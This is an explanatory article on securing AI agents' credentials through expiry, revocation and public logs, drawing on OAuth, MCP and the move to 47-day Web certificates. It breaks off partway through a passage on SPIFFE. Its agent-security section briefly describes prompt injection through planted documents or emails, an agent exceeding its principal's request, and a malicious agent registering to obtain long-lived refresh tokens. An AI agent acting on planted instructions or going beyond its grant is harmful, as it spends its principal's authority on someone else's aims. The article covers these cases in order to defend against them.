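# Short-lived credentials for AI agents, compared with revocation and public logging

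## Credentials, grants, expiry, revocation and public logs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task for someone by calling other software. It might read a mailbox, query a database or place an order. The software it calls cannot directly identify who set the task. It receives a request along with a credential, which is a signed object, such as a certificate or a token, that the holder presents to prove identity or permission. Anyone who lets an agent act in their name therefore has an interest in limiting what its credentials permit and for how long.

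There are three common ways to guard against misuse of a credential. With expiry, the issuer writes a date into the credential after which it stops working. With revocation, someone withdraws the credential before that date. With public logging, the issuer records each credential in a public log, where outsiders may notice one that should not exist. All three are older than AI agents and come from website security and the practice of letting one web application use another on a customer's behalf.

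### The purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture maker allows an AI purchasing agent to order screws, glue and timber from one supplier for 90 days. The agent runs day and night and makes two calls a second to the supplier's ordering service, mostly to check prices and stock, and occasionally to place an order. With each call it presents an access token that expires five minutes after issue. When one token expires, the agent obtains another.

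The furniture maker is the principal, the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. The service that creates and signs the tokens is the issuer. The supplier's ordering service is the relying party, because it receives the credential and decides whether to accept it. The arrangement follows OAuth 2.0, a standard framework for giving software limited access to an account, which Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes with a different set of names:

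| Role | In the example | OAuth's name |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The furniture maker | Resource owner |
| Agent | The purchasing agent | Client |
| Issuer | The service that signs the agent's tokens | Authorization server |
| Relying party | The supplier's ordering service | Resource server |

Before OAuth, a customer who wanted a printing service to fetch her photos from a storage site had to give the printing service her password. As Hardt points out, this gave the printing service far more access than it needed, and she could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shut out every other service that used it. An OAuth access token has its own scope and lifetime, so the furniture maker can let the agent order screws without letting it change the delivery address or the bank details.

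Terminology varies across the literature. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies "principal" to every layer of the system, from the human user through the deploying organisation and its agents to the tool endpoint, but treats the human at the top as the source of legitimate authority. It also emphasises that an agent may hold a valid token and lack the authority for a particular request. If the furniture maker asked for screws and the agent orders a forklift, a token whose scope covers "orders" will still pass the supplier's check.

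### Ninety days and five minutes

The example has two durations in it, and they belong to different things. The 90 days belong to the grant, which is the underlying decision that the agent may order from this supplier. The five minutes belong to the credential. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a grant in much the same way, as a delegation of part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. (Hardt's "authorization grant" is something else: a credential that represents the decision and that the client exchanges for an access token.)

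An issuer can sign many credentials under one grant. It would take 25,920 consecutive five-minute tokens to cover the 90 days. Each new token is a renewal, and in OAuth the agent usually renews with a refresh token, a second and normally longer-lived credential that it sends only to the issuer, never to the supplier.

*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes the expiry of a refresh token from the expiry of the authorization behind it. An application can use a refresh token to get new access tokens under an existing authorization, but not to extend that authorization, and neither kind of token may outlast it. In the draft's example, a user authorizes an application for 10 days, and the issuer requires the application to exchange its refresh token at least once every 7 days. On day 0, the issuer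 reports 7 days left on the refresh token and 10 on the authorization. After an exchange on day 2, it reports 7 and 8. After another on day 7, it reports 3 and 3, because the new refresh token cannot outlast the authorization. If the application instead keeps its first refresh token for 8 days before trying to exchange it, the issuer refuses, although the user's authorization has 2 days left.

The gap is far wider for the purchasing agent. On day 40, its access token will stop working within five minutes, but its authority to buy has 50 days left. "Short-lived" describes only the token, and even then the term is imprecise unless the lifetime is stated. A short-lived credential is one that should expire before anybody would normally revoke it. For OAuth tokens that can mean an hour or less, while on the Web people use the term alongside certificates whose maximum lifetime is falling to 47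 days.

### How expiry works

A credential expires without anyone having to act. The issuer writes an expiry date into the token and signs the whole token. When the token arrives, the ordering service checks the signature and compares the date with its own clock, without having to contact the issuer.

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) set out a standard format for such tokens, with the expiry date in a field named "exp". Authlib's *RFC7519*, part of a software library's documentation, reproduces the rule that a relying party must not accept the token on or after that time. The same text lets implementers add a small leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, to allow for differences between clocks. A few minutes matter little for a certificate that lasts for weeks, but with a two-minute leeway the supplier accepts a five-minute token for seven minutes.

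When an access token expires, the agent gets a refusal that gives expiry as the reason, and it may then request a new token and retry the call. This barely disrupts an agent in good standing. The weakness of expiry is that the issuer sets the time in advance. If the furniture maker has second thoughts two minutes after a token is issued, the token's expiry time does not change.

### How revocation works

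Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or grant before it expires. A signature stays mathematically valid once made. According to API Evangelist (2026), a commentator's blog about software interfaces, revoking a token therefore means getting newer information to the relying party, at the point of enforcement, than the token carries.

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the kind of token, as *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains. Some tokens are only reference numbers, so the supplier must ask the issuer on every call what the number stands for. A revocation therefore takes effect at the next call, which for the purchasing agent is half a second away. Other tokens are self-contained, and the supplier can check them without contacting another service. It is not notified of a revocation unless the two services have built a separate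 channel for this, and even then some servers may be notified later than others. As an alternative to immediate revocation, the paper suggests short-lived access tokens that the client refreshes as needed. The idea that expiry could partly replace revocation is thus at least as old as 2013.

The exposure window is the time during which a relying party still accepts a credential that should no longer work. Suppose the agent obtains a self-contained token at 10:00 that expires at 10:05. At 10:02 the furniture maker withdraws the grant, and the issuer refuses all further renewals. A supplier that checks only the signature and the date, with no leeway, keeps taking orders until 10:05, so the exposure window is three minutes.

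### How a public log works

A transparency log is a public, append-only record whose operator cannot alter or drop entries without leaving evidence. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, the logging scheme for Web certificates that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The logs let other people find out when an issuer has signed a certificate it should not have signed, but the specification is explicit that they do not prevent the issuer from signing it.

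The evidence of tampering comes from a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short value. Its building block is a hash function: a procedure that turns any input into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can in practice find a second input with the same result. Take a log with seven entries. The log hashes each entry separately, which gives H1 to H7. Then it joins neighbours and hashes again, level by level:

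- H12 = hash(H1, H2), H34 = hash(H3, H4), H56 = hash(H5, H6), with H7 left over
- H1234 = hash(H12, H34) and H567 = hash(H56, H7)
- root = hash(H1234, H567)

(In the real scheme, the log puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of joined hashes, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.) Changing one character in entry 4 changes H4, which changes H34, H1234 and the root. The log signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a signed tree head, which commits the operator to the exact contents of the list at that size.

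A checker can confirm that entry 4 is in the log without seeing the other six entries. The log supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes, H3, H12 and H567. The checker hashes entry 4 to get H4, combines it with H3 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, combines that with H567, and compares the result with the root in the signed tree head. Doubling the size of a log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

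A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the checker kept the tree head from when the log had three entries, whose root was hash(H12, H3). The log now supplies H3, H4, H12 and H567. The checker rebuilds the old root from H12 and H3, and the new root from all four hashes. An operator who had removed entry 2 since then could not supply four hashes that reproduce both roots.

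Finding bad entries requires a monitor, a party that reads the log and looks for entries that should not exist. Laurie and colleagues require a monitor to inspect every new entry in each log it watches and to confirm that the entries produce the root in the signed tree head. A domain owner who finds a certificate that it never ordered for its domain can then ask the issuer to revoke it. However, a dishonest log could show one tree to the domain owner and another to everyone else. Each tree would be internally consistent, so readers could detect the difference only by comparing tree heads with each other. Until they have a routine way to do that, the specification's advice is to treat each log as a trusted third party.

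Certificate Transparency covers the certificates of public Web servers. Laurie and colleagues do not expect even client certificates to be logged publicly as a rule, though they note that the mechanism would work for any binary data. A log of purchasing tokens would therefore extend the idea. If the issuer kept one, the furniture maker could monitor it for tokens issued to agents it had never approved, and those tokens would stay on record long after they expired.

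### Bearer credentials and key-bound credentials

A token's expiry date does not determine who may use it. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the companion standard on bearer tokens, define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder. If a five-minute token leaks from the agent's error logs one minute after issue, whoever finds it has four minutes to place orders with it. Jones and Hardt recommend lifetimes of an hour or less for this reason. They also recommend that the issuer name the intended relying party in the token, so that a token for one supplier does not work at another.

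The alternative is to tie the token to a cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one way to do it:

1. The agent holds a pair of keys, one private and one public. When it requests a token, it attaches a short statement that it has signed with the private key.
2. The issuer ties the token to the matching public key.
3. With every call to the supplier, the agent signs a fresh statement that covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
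4. The supplier checks that the signature matches the key to which the issuer tied the token, and refuses the call if it does not.

A stolen token is useless without the private key, however long the token lasts. This protection doesn't cover malicious code running inside the client on the agent's own machine, which can use the key without copying it. Fett and colleagues put that threat outside the scope of their design.

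Prompt injection is a simpler way to misuse an AI agent's credentials than stealing them. An attacker plants instructions in a document or an email, and the agent reads them and acts on them. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization, because the agent follows the attacker's text with the authority of the human at the top of the delegation chain. A purchasing agent that has been misled this way signs the attacker's order with its own key and sends it with its own unexpired token, so every check passes.

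### Which can stand in for which

Expiry limits how long authority lasts, revocation ends it early, and logging makes its issuance visible. It is an open question which of these can replace the others, and in particular whether a short enough expiry makes revocation and logging unnecessary.

The case for short-lived credentials is strongest against revocation. If the issuer stops renewing, the supplier accepts the last access token for at most *L* + *s* after the furniture maker's decision, where *L* is the token's lifetime and *s* is the leeway on the supplier's clock. With a five-minute lifetime and two minutes of leeway, that is seven minutes, and five minutes is enough for 600 calls. Revocation also leaves a window, equal to the time *D* that the news takes to reach the supplier. If *L* + *s* is no longer than *D*, or if the furniture maker can accept a window of *L* + *s*, a revocation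 message to the supplier adds very little.

Five-minute expiry can replace the revocation message to the supplier, but only if the issuer stops renewing the agent's tokens. Somebody still has to tell the issuer to stop, which means revoking the grant. Otherwise, the agent gets a new token every five minutes until the grant ends on day 90.

Revocation is a worse substitute for expiry than expiry is for revocation, because someone would have to remember to revoke every credential that is no longer needed, and people forget. Watson lists clearing out old credentials that still work as one advantage of putting a time limit on refresh tokens.

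Logging is harder to replace, or to use as a replacement. When a monitor finds a bad entry, someone must still revoke the credential or wait for it to expire. An expiry date, in turn, doesn't reveal that a token exists. If an intruder persuades the issuer to sign five-minute tokens for a second agent on the furniture maker's account, the intruder can collect a new token each time one expires. Without a log, the furniture maker may not find out until the supplier's invoice arrives.

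## Why Web certificates are moving from revocation to expiry

On the Web, expiry is already partly replacing revocation. When a browser (the relying party) opens a website over HTTPS, the site presents a certificate that ties its domain name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer, usually called a certificate authority, is supposed to check that whoever requests a certificate controls the domain. Anyone who obtains the private key and can intercept visitors' connections can pose as the website until the certificate expires.

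For years issuers gave Web certificates lifetimes of a year or more and relied on revocation if something went wrong before they expired. In April 2025 issuers and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime to 47 days by 2029.

### Ballot SC-081v3

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for public website certificates. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the change in the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), and Google Chrome, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed it. Twenty-five issuers voted for it, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that took part (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted in favour.

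The maximum lifetime falls in three steps, whose dates appear in The SSL Store's *Industry to Shift to 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificate Validity by 2029*. The arithmetic behind them comes from Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, a thread on the Forum's mailing list:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Wilson's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 398 days | A leap year (366) + a month (31) + 1 day |
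| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | The longest six months (184) + half a month (15) + 1 day |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | The longest three months (92) + about a quarter of a month (7) + 1 day |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | The longest month (31) + half a month (15) + 1 day |

Each limit is a calendar period plus some slack for late renewals. Wilson first proposed 45 days for the last step, then raised it to 47 so that issuers could offer 45-day certificates with some margin below the maximum. Many sites renew two thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime, which is day 30 for a 45-day certificate.

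The ballot also cuts how long an issuer may rely on a check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Under the old rules, an issuer could sign a certificate 398 days after checking the domain, and the certificate could run for another 398 days, so it could still work 796 days after the last check. Under the final rules, the maximum is 57 days.

In 2019, all seven browser makers that voted on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* supported cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to roughly a year, but issuers rejected the ballot by 20 votes to 11. According to *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (Ristić, 2025), Apple then imposed the change on its own in 2020, and issuers had to comply because Apple's products were too important to their customers. By 2025 issuers knew that a browser maker could impose a shorter limit even if they voted against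 it, so the absence of votes against SC-081v3 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

### Certified facts go stale

Wilson argued for the ballot on the grounds that the facts in a certificate go out of date, that revocation does not reliably deal with outdated certificates, and that browsers reliably enforce expiry. He also hoped that shorter lifetimes would limit the damage from issuers' mistakes, encourage automation and make it easier to replace a broken cryptographic algorithm.

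A certificate records what the issuer believed on the day it signed. It stays the same even if the domain later passes to a new owner or the owner moves the site to another hosting company. The main evidence that certificates often become outdated in this way comes from *Stale TLS Certificates*, a 2023 paper by Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues for the Internet Measurement Conference. They treat a certificate as a kind of cache, a stored answer that saves repeated lookups but can go out of date. Ma also presented the findings to the Forum in October 2024, in a talk of the same name (2024).

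The researchers wanted to know how often an outsider ends up with a working key for somebody else's domain. They started with about 5 billion certificates from public Certificate Transparency logs and looked for three kinds of event:

- **A key leaks.** The researchers downloaded issuers' revocation lists every day from November 2022 to May 2023 and matched the entries to logged certificates. Issuers had given key compromise as the reason in 286,000 cases. GoDaddy accounted for more than 65% of these, after a breach of its hosting service.
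- **A domain gets a new owner.** Registration records for .com and .net show when somebody registered a domain afresh. The researchers looked for certificates that were already in force on that date and had not yet expired. They found 7.7 million, and in each case the previous owner could still have had the key.
- **A customer leaves a hosting service.** Cloudflare, which delivers websites on its customers' behalf, can obtain certificates for them and keep the private keys itself. Using daily scans of domain settings, the researchers found 854,000 unexpired certificates for domains that had moved away from Cloudflare in three months of 2022.

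These figures are lower bounds because the method misses domains that change hands without a new registration and covers only one hosting service, though managed TLS arrangements of this kind are common. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) makes the general point that a platform that creates and stores a site's key may keep it after the customer has left. Half of the stale certificates left by a change of owner had at least 90 days left before expiry, and the median for customers who left Cloudflare was 300 days.

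Ma and colleagues then simulated a maximum lifetime of 90 days. Their abstract reports a 75% decrease in outsiders' access to working keys. Their introduction gives more cautious estimates of 42–70% fewer stale certificates and 29–67% fewer days of staleness, and they describe even these as optimistic. By either account, the limit would remove a large part of the problem, but the ranges are a better guide to how much than the 75% figure.

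The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed hands and found that about 1% had links to malware or malicious web addresses while the certificate was stale. They had no data on whether anybody had used a stale certificate in an attack, so the study measures only how many people could impersonate a website they do not own.

### Why browsers carry on when a revocation check fails

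A domain owner who learns of a stale certificate can ask the issuer to revoke it. The browser then has to check for the revocation, which it can do in two standard ways.

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file listing the serial numbers of certificates that the issuer revoked before they expired. The browser downloads the file and checks whether the website's certificate is on it. The issuer doesn't learn which website the visitor is opening, but the file can be large, and the browser's copy may be out of date.

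With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the issuer's server about a single certificate and gets back a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. The answer is small, but the browser has to contact another server before it can be sure of the website. A page that loads images and scripts from many domains may need dozens of these queries. The issuer also learns which internet address is visiting which site.

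A browser that checks whether a certificate has been revoked sometimes gets no answer. It could refuse to open the site, a policy known as hard-fail, but then a fault at one issuer would make every website that uses its certificates unreachable. Hard-fail would also cause trouble on hotel Wi-Fi, where the network blocks most traffic until the guest has logged in. Browsers that check for revocation therefore tend to soft-fail, which means they accept the certificate if they get no answer.

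If a browser connects even when its OCSP query gets no reply, that defeats the purpose of checking whether the certificate has been revoked. Suppose a thief has stolen a bank's private key and the bank has had the certificate revoked. To use the key, the thief has to intercept traffic between a customer and the bank. Someone in that position can usually block the customer's OCSP query as well, so the browser gets no reply and connects to the thief.

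Many programs don't check whether a certificate has been revoked. Ma and colleagues reported in 2023 that Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary website certificates for revocation, while Firefox and Safari often used a soft-fail policy. Tools that software uses to call other software, such as curl, skipped the check by default. Firefox was strict in one case, refusing to connect if a certificate carried a "must-staple" mark, which requires the website to attach a recent OCSP answer, and the answer was missing. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020) attributes the lack of checking to the resources it takes, which are greater than for any other check a browser makes on a certificate because checking revocation often needs network traffic.

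Revocation also depends on people to notice the problem, report it and act on the report. The Forum's rules require issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, which assumes that website operators can replace a certificate within a day. Wilson told the Forum in February 2025 that such fast replacement had never become a reality, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-02-13 Minutes of the Server Certificate Working Group* (2025). Henry Birge-Lee, who studies real attacks on certificates, wrote in Wilson's thread that some victims never work out how the attack happened and others don't want to admit to it in public. He said that far more of the malicious certificates he had studied had expired than had been revoked.

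### What expiry does differently

A browser checks a certificate's expiry date just as the supplier checks a token's, without contacting the issuer, so an attacker who controls the network has no message to block. The case for short lifetimes depends entirely on the fact that a certificate stops working if its renewal goes missing, but keeps working if a revocation notice does.

The idea is much older than the ballot. In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest asked why relying parties should have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. He proposed that the relying party decide how recent the evidence of a certificate's validity must be and that the certificate's holder supply it, in the simplest case by presenting a newer certificate. Topalovic and colleagues applied this to websites in *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (2012), suggesting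 lifetimes of about four days, roughly as long as browsers kept a stored OCSP answer. A browser with a stored answer could already accept a revoked certificate for that long, so a four-day certificate without revocation would protect visitors about as well.

Browsers enforce certificate expiry dates more reliably than other software does. In the CA/Browser Forum ballot, Wilson calls this enforcement "incredibly reliable", which is a fair description of browsers, since they show a full-page warning when a certificate has expired. *Missed Opportunities* (2022), a study of industrial devices on the internet, found 3,062 hosts that still used expired certificates from public issuers. The share ranged from 1.8% to 38% depending on the communication protocol. The researchers inferred that the programs connecting to these hosts did not check the date, since otherwise the connections would have failed.

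Even a program that checks expiry dates may check only once, because a browser and a server that have made a full connection can later resume it with a shared secret and skip the certificate. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) points out that TLS 1.3, the protocol behind HTTPS, suggests considering the certificate's lifetime when a connection is resumed but does not require it. Expiry is therefore reliable only when the software checks the certificate.

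### Let's Encrypt's 160-hour certificates

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, has gone furthest in moving from revocation to expiry. Helme says in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* that it issues far more certificates than any other issuer, so its choices affect much of the Web.

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. The main reason was privacy, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). Let's Encrypt did not deliberately keep records of who had visited which site, but it could have kept some by accident, or a government could have compelled it to collect them. The service was also a burden to run, with about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only in lists.

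In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made much shorter-lived certificates available to everyone. They last 160 hours, or just over six days (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). In 2023, ballot SC-063 created a category of short-lived website certificates for which issuers need not provide any revocation information. The limit for this category was 10 days at first and is now 7, which is 8 hours longer than the new certificates last.

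For certificates in this category, the Forum's rules accept expiry as a full substitute for revocation. If somebody steals the key an hour after issue, the website's visitors may be exposed for the remaining 159 hours. That is a long time for a bank. The realistic comparison, however, is with a 90-day certificate whose revocation never reaches the visitor's browser, which leaves them exposed for up to 90 days. (The exemption does not extend to logging: browsers still expect to find these certificates in public logs.)

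The 160-hour certificates are optional, except for certificates that name an IP address instead of a domain, where they are compulsory because IP addresses change hands more often. Website operators select them in an ACME client, a program that requests and renews certificates automatically. McPherrin says Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, since many operators have not fully automated their renewals.

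Most websites are moving more slowly. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, which it last updated in July 2026, the default is still 90 days and the vast majority of its certificates have that lifetime. The timetable for shortening it is in ISRG's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, from the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt:

| Date | Certificate lifetime | Reuse of a domain check |
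|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 90 days | 30 days |
| 13 May 2026 | 45 days, for operators who opt in | – |
| 10 February 2027 | 64 days by default | 10 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 45 days by default | 7 hours |

Let's Encrypt will shorten its certificates to 45 days about a year before the Forum requires 47, and its limit on reusing domain checks will be far stricter than the Forum's 10 days. Operators whose software renews every 60 days regardless of the expiry date will have to change that schedule, or their certificates will expire before they are renewed.

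### Would 100 days have been enough?

Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek academic issuer, raised the most detailed objection in a December 2024 reply to Wilson's thread. He agreed that Let's Encrypt had shown that 90-day certificates were workable for most domain owners, but he wanted the reductions to stop at 100 days, both for certificate lifetimes and for the reuse of domain checks. He thought it was unrealistic to recheck every domain on the internet every 10 days.

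Zacharopoulos thought that Ma and colleagues had exaggerated the danger. A company that hires a hosting service accepts the risk that the service will misuse its key, just as it does with its own system administrators. A former host that turned malicious would probably misuse the key within days, so it would make little difference whether the certificate had 47 or 100 days left. Zacharopoulos thought the domain's owner should have the old certificate revoked.

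Ryan Dickson of Google Chrome answered with an example. Bob registers example.com and has a hosting service obtain a 398-day certificate for it. The next day he gives up the domain, and Alice registers it. The hosting service may hold the key to a valid certificate for Alice's domain for more than a year, although she has never dealt with the service or accepted that risk. Zacharopoulos replied that Alice could look up the unexpired certificates for her new domain in the public logs and ask the issuers to revoke them. He added that an attacker would need both to hold the key and to intercept her visitors' traffic, a combination he expected to be extremely rare.

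Alice's remedy works if she knows to look and if her visitors' browsers act on the revocation. Zacharopoulos pointed out that browser makers kept improving their use of revocation lists, so that a revocation could reach their users within hours. That is better than the earlier soft-fail checks, and it weakens the claim that revocation cannot work on the Web. Dickson answered that better browsers solve only part of the problem, because issuers and website operators also have to act, and often don't.

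Roman Fischer of SwissSign, another issuer, asked which actual incidents a shorter lifetime would have prevented. Nobody in the thread named one that clearly depended on the difference between 100 days and 47. Birge-Lee came closest, because he had seen attackers obtain a certificate by fraud and use it more than once on the same victim. He argued that forcing them to renew might have stopped them, since attackers often lose the servers and network links they used to fool the issuer, and victims often move to a better-protected host after an attack. But the repeat attacks he described came within several days of the first, and he acknowledged that many of his cases fell inside a 47-day lifetime. His evidence therefore supports a lifetime of a few days more strongly than one of 47.

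Dickson objected to the question because interception leaves few public traces and victims may keep quiet, so a lack of known incidents does not show that there were none. He compared relying on the lack of reports to leaving your door unlocked at night because nobody has robbed you yet. Fischer accepted this but still wanted to know where the best balance lay, since the same money and effort could go into other defences.

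A rough calculation helps here. Suppose that a site renews two thirds of the way through each certificate's lifetime, and that somebody steals its current key at a random moment. The newest certificate then has, on average, two thirds of its lifetime left:

| Lifetime | Average time left for the thief |
|---|---|
| 398 days | 265 days |
| 100 days | 67 days |
| 47 days | 31 days |
| 160 hours | 4.4 days |

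Shortening certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 100 removes about 199 days of exposure, and going on to 47 removes about 35 more. Zacharopoulos was therefore right that most of the gain comes early, at least if revocation plays no part and each extra day of exposure does the same harm. Wilson told the Forum in February 2025 that each reduction brings the same kind of benefit and extends it to more certificates, and he did not claim that 47 days was a threshold for something new.

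The other worry was cost, and site owners had told Zacharopoulos that they could not predict how much theirs would rise. At the February meeting, Wendy Brown of the US Federal PKI Management Authority asked what would happen to customers who cannot change anything during an event, and Tadahiko Ito of the Japanese issuer SECOM worried about forcing customers to automate. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt responded that automation costs money at the start but saves it later, and that automated renewals fail much less often than manual ones. Ristić had expected the change but was less comfortable about the state of the tools. Most web servers had no built-in support for ACME, and he found that even Apache, which did, took some learning.

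SECOM abstained. It accepted shorter lifetimes in principle but could not fully endorse 47 days, according to *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, a blog post by AppViewX, which sells certificate-management software. HARICA voted yes. In Wilson's voting thread, *Voting Period Begins* (2025), Zacharopoulos wrote that he was optimistic about the timetable and expected the Forum to adjust it if members brought concrete evidence of problems.

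### What carries over to AI agents

The reasoning behind the ballot applies almost unchanged to the purchasing agent. The furniture maker may switch suppliers or lose confidence in the agent before a token expires, which would leave the token as stale as Bob's certificate. A revocation message to the supplier can get lost, but a token that isn't renewed stops working without a message, as long as the supplier's software checks the expiry date. The industrial devices are a reason to test whether the software performs that check.

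Revocation may work better for agents than it has for websites, though. A browser deals with millions of websites it has never seen, and people will not accept one that refuses to open a site whenever the issuer's server is down. The supplier deals with a small number of customers and may need to consult only one issuer, so it could check with that issuer on every order and refuse the order if no answer came.

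The reasoning behind the 47-day figure does not apply to agents. Wilson arrived at the figure by adding some slack to a month, for website operators who in many cases still renewed by hand and had until 2029 to stop. It reflects how often they could reasonably replace a certificate, not how much damage someone could do with one before it expired. The purchasing agent renews without human help, and at two calls a second it could make about 8.1 million calls on a single 47-day credential.

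## How OAuth tokens and SPIFFE identities expire

Once a program can renew its own credentials, their lifetimes can fall from weeks to minutes. OAuth tokens can be this short-lived, and they grant permissions, such as the purchasing agent's permission to order from the supplier. SPIFFE, a set of standards for identifying running programs, provides similarly short-lived credentials for identities. An agent may need both kinds because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a service can know which agent sent a request without knowing whether that agent is allowed to carry out the requested action.

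### From approval to the first token

When an agent acts for somebody else, OAuth normally starts with that person's approval. The details vary, and the version below follows the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of a standard (MCP for short) for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. Suppose the supplier offers its ordering service over MCP:

1. The agent calls the ordering service without a token. The service refuses the call and tells the agent where to find out which issuer it trusts.
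2. The agent contacts that issuer and identifies itself, for instance with a web address where the issuer can read the agent's details.
3. The agent makes up a random secret and keeps it. It then opens the issuer's approval page in a browser for the furniture maker's buyer. The link contains a hash of the secret, the permissions the agent wants and the address of the ordering service.
4. The buyer signs in and approves. The issuer sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code.
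5. The agent sends the code and the secret to the issuer. The issuer hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash in the link, and returns an access token and perhaps a refresh token.
6. The agent calls the ordering service again, this time with the access token.

Somebody who intercepts the code on its way through the browser cannot exchange it for a token without the random secret. The link contained only the secret's hash, which cannot be reversed. This technique is called PKCE, and MCP clients must use it.

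The buyer is needed only for the approval. From then on the agent deals with the issuer by itself, for up to 90 days.

### What the supplier checks

An access token in the JWT format is a short list of named fields with a signature over all of them. The purchasing agent's token might contain these:

| Field | Value | The supplier's check |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The issuer's web address | It must be an issuer the supplier trusts |
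| aud (audience) | The ordering service's web address | It must be the supplier's own service |
| scope | Read prices, place orders | It must cover the requested operation |
| exp (expiry) | 10:05:00, stored as a count of seconds since 1970 | It must be later than the time on the supplier's clock |

The supplier downloads the issuer's public key in advance. When an order arrives at 10:03, it uses the key to check the token's signature and then checks the fields, all on its own computer. By 10:06 the same token has expired, so the supplier returns status code 401, which MCP requires for invalid or expired tokens. If the agent tries to change the delivery address, which its scope does not cover, the supplier should return 403. A new token with the same scope would fix the first problem but not the second.

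MCP clients must send the token with every HTTP request, and an earlier revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) explicitly required this even within a single session. The supplier can therefore notice the expiry at the agent's next call, half a second later.

The audience check confines a token to one relying party. Suppose the furniture maker's agent also buys varnish from a second supplier, and a dishonest employee there copies its token. If the timber supplier trusts the same issuer, the signature and date will pass, and only the audience field will show that the token was meant for somebody else. MCP clients must name the intended server when they request a token, and servers must reject tokens meant for others. Developers still often leave out both steps, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software and so has some interest in pointing this out.

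MCP also forbids a server from passing the agent's token to another service. If the supplier's service needs to book a courier through another company's software, it must obtain a separate token from an issuer the courier trusts. That token has its own expiry time, which may differ from that of the agent's token.

### Getting the next token

The issuer's reply normally includes the access token's lifetime in seconds, 300 in this case, so the agent can send its refresh token shortly before 10:05 instead of waiting for a refusal. The issuer decides whether to recheck the furniture maker's permission before it signs a new access token.

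Short-lived access tokens are practical only if the agent has a refresh token. Without one, the buyer might have to approve the agent again every five minutes. An issuer that does not provide refresh tokens would in practice have to make its access tokens last much longer, which defeats the purpose of using short-lived credentials. MCP lets the issuer decide whether to provide refresh tokens, and clients must not assume that they will get one.

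The July 2026 revision of MCP includes guidance for clients on requesting refresh tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, explains that traditional OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time across several systems. In an account published by the software company Arcade, a contributor to the new text gives 15 minutes as a possible lifetime for an access token.

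A Model Context Protocol proposal acknowledges a drawback of refresh tokens. An agent describes itself when it registers with an issuer, so a malicious one can claim to support refresh tokens and obtain credentials that last far longer than an access token. The proposal lets issuers add their own checks, such as a list of approved domains or a review of the agent's reputation, before deciding whether to issue a refresh token.

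A long-running agent can also accumulate permissions even though each of its tokens is short-lived. Suppose the buyer at first allowed the agent only to read prices. When the agent tries to place an order, the supplier refuses and names the missing permission. The agent should then ask the issuer for a new token that covers both the permissions it requested before and the new one, so that it keeps the access it still needs. The request grows each time the agent needs another permission. A five-minute expiry limits how long each token lasts, but the next token can have the same wide scope.

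### How SPIFFE identifies a running program

The purchasing agent also has to prove its identity to the issuer and perhaps to other software at the furniture maker. The traditional way to do this is with a password or key stored in a configuration file. Such a secret often has no expiry date, and anyone who can read the file can pose as the agent.

SPIFFE replaces the stored secret with evidence about the program itself. The software that does this is usually SPIRE, which SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes as one implementation of the standards among several. A central SPIRE server acts as the issuer, and a small SPIRE process runs on each machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls this process an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, so it is called the local process here.) The credential is a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document, or SVID. The agent gets one as follows:

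1. **The machine identifies itself.** The local process sends the server evidence of where it is running. On Amazon's cloud this can be an identity document for the virtual machine, and on a physical computer it can be a certificate tied to a security chip.
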